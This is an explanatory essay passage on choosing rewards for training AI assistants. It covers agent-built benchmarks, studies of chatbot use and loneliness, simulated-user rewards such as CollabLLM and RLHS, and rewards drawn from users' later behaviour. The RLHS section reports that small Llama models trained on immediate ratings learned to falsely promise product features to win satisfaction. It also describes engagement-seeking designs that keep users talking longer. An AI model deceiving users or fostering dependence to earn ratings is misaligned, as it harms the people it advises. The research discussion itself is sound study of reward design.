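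### Choosing what is worth doing

The authors in that experiment supplied the research questions. Researchers at Meta let an agent choose for itself. Li and colleagues, whose work on expert-aligned rubrics appeared earlier, had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, build benchmarks for research agents over ten rounds of revision. A good benchmark has to be hard for current models, so a low score is better. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, did on the best version of each:

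| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed plan and selected sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed plan and selected sources | 84.4 |

Rebuttal Bench evaluates whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model can avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed.

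A model judge found a benchmark whose files gave away the answers, and a source that the agent had cited but never retrieved. Scores alone would not have revealed either fault, since a leaked answer key raises scores just as an easy task does. But the judge could not make an easy benchmark hard. On a third benchmark, about hidden bugs in training code, progress stalled after five rounds. The researchers then split the run in two and added three instructions to one branch, including one to use complete source files instead of short excerpts. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the final benchmark built with the instructions and 88.1 on the one built without them.

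The evidence is limited, because there was only one fully autonomous run and each benchmark had ten tasks. The detailed plans came with hand-selected sources, so either could explain the gains. Muse Spark also built the benchmarks, attempted them and judged their quality. A difficult benchmark isn't necessarily useful, and the experiment didn't test whether other researchers learned anything from the results.

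Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task especially relevant to post-training because the model has to judge an argument that someone else has already written.

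The evidence from social science is more mixed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They also mention broader analyses that found AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. These results are compatible if models have learned to plan a study well but not to choose its subject.

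Choosing a research subject is hard partly because researchers may need years to find out whether a question was worth asking, whereas a flaw in a study's design is visible in the plan. This delay is also why experts disagree about which questions are worth asking. A model judge trained on which papers mattered in the past may simply favor questions similar to those in earlier work.

### Following people for weeks

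Nearly all of the benefit or harm from personal advice and companionship comes later. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

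People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness. They also saw other people less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. The two preregistered questions in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern the type of voice and the topic, not the amount of use.

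The randomized comparisons are more reliable but harder to turn into a reward. After four weeks, people assigned to have personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could choose any topic. A developer would still have to decide which effect matters more.

With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text. But holding time constant can hide part of a design's effect. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If longer use causes loneliness, the engaging voice could help at any given length of use and still do harm overall by keeping people talking longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant better or worse off.

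*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment that compared an AI that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 percentage points more than the other AI did. Its effect on mood then shrank by 0.12 points per session, or 2.4 points over 20 sessions, and it did not improve psychological or social health. A rater who scored the first conversation would have preferred the relationship-seeking AI, and so would a model judge that predicted the rater's choices perfectly.

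People's opinions of a chatbot can change after only a few days of use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For some participants, the chatbot had access to earlier sessions or their answers to a survey, while for others it had no information about them. How close participants felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. A developer who added a memory feature and saw ratings improve over a week might therefore credit the feature for a change that would have happened anyway. Akbulut and colleagues also cite research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice about their health, careers and relationships after 20 minutes of conversation, so bad advice can have real consequences.

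Evidence on longer relationships with AI is harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that heavy early use did not directly predict lower well-being later. However, heavy early users tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being. The associations were small, and the study measured both continued use and well-being at the follow-up, so unhappiness could have led people to keep using their companions instead of resulting from that use.

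Some chatbots do seem to help. In a six-week randomized trial, students with access to Flourish, a well-being app, gained in positive emotions and sense of belonging compared with a control group (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026). Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for four weeks without a control group (*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, 2026). People often look for help when they feel unusually bad and would have improved somewhat without it, so the Flourish trial is much better evidence.

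These studies measured the effects of finished products. None compared a policy trained on human ratings with one trained against a model judge, so we can't use them to determine which kind of rater leads to better long-term results. But they show that a good first impression, which is all either rater can score from one reply, predicts those results poorly.

### Simulating what happens next

Since developers can't wait a month for each reward, some researchers have a model simulate the future. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by the conversations it might lead to. A simulated user continues the conversation several times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the results:

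$$\text{reward}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(t,m,f\mid g)\big].$$

Here t is the conversation so far, m is the new reply, f is a simulated continuation, g is the user's goal, and R scores the whole conversation. A judge that looks only at the next reply might prefer an immediate draft of a cover letter, but this reward can be higher for a question about the job if the question leads to a better letter three turns later. *CollabLLM* reports that fine-tuning on these comparisons produces replies that better fit the user's overall goal.

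The method depends on how realistic the simulated user is. Suppose a letter is worth 0.5 if the assistant asks nothing, 0.7 after one question and 0.8 after two. If the simulated user always answers, the policy learns to ask two questions. But if one in five real users gives up at each question, the average values are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.51, so asking one question is best. Comparing simulated users' behavior with real conversation logs is a fairly easy way to check this realism. The choice of R is harder to check, because it still requires a judge and even a good letter may not lead to a job.

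Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate what happens after the conversation ends. They argue that immediate feedback depends on what the user expects to happen, and that the assistant's reply can change those expectations. A policy can therefore earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. This no longer works if the rater learns the outcome before giving the rating.

They tested this in a simulated shop. The assistant knew the price and features of three products, while a simulated customer had to rely on what it was told. The customer's true benefit was:

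- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest assistant says so, the customer buys nothing, and the benefit is 0. An assistant that falsely promises 8K makes a sale and may immediately get a high rating, but the benefit is −1.

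Small Llama models trained on immediate ratings learned to make such false promises. Their satisfaction scores rose throughout training while the true benefit fell below zero. When the rater saw the outcome of the purchase before giving a rating, satisfaction and true benefit both rose. Liang and colleagues found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. In a study with real participants, the method improved both benefit and satisfaction.

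In both cases, a larger Llama model simulated the raters in training. A model judge that knew the outcome did better than one that didn't, with no new human labels. The improvement in this experiment came from information about the future, and human raters who saw only the conversation could have made the same mistake.

The shop is an easy case because the simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it can't look up how a marriage or a career will turn out. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator still removes the incentive to mislead, since the assistant's words can't alter the simulated outcome. That seems right, but the assistant can learn to recommend actions whose results the simulator overestimates. If simulated landlords usually agree to lower the rent, the assistant will learn to suggest that tenants ask. Real landlords might refuse, and nothing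 in the training would reveal the mistake. Li and colleagues at Meta also use simulated people to train research agents to work better with humans, so their method also depends on how closely the simulation matches real behavior.

### Rewards from later behavior

Data from real users could correct the simulator. A developer might reward replies based on what people do days or weeks later, such as keeping the code or reporting that a difficult conversation with a sister went well. Complimenting the user is less likely to produce these results than to earn a thumbs-up.

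Continued use is the easiest behavior to record, but rewarding it is dangerous. In the MIT and OpenAI study, people spent about 42% more time with the engaging voice than with text. A policy rewarded for time spent would learn to be more engaging whether or not its users were better off. Counting return visits has the same fault, because it can reward an assistant for making users unable to decide things alone and penalize it for teaching them to solve their own problems. Rewarding code that is still in use after six months doesn't encourage dependence in this way, though code can also survive because people are afraid to change it.

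Developers could ask users directly whether the advice worked, but the answers would be noisy. Luck, other people and the user's own effort affect whether a job interview goes well, and satisfied users may be more likely to reply. Suppose that 50% of users of an old version say after a month that their problem is solved, and that a new version raises this to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need roughly

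$$\frac{2\times 0.5\times 0.5\times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.02^2}=9{,}800$$

answers for each version. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect that many before a major release. It can't collect them for every reply in a training run, and by the time the answers arrive, the policy will have changed.

A model judge could help fill that gap. A developer could train it to predict, from the original conversation, what users will report a month later, then use its predictions as the reward. The judge would learn from reported outcomes instead of first impressions, but training would still push the policy toward replies whose benefits the judge overestimates. The developer would therefore have to keep collecting reports from new users a month after their conversations.
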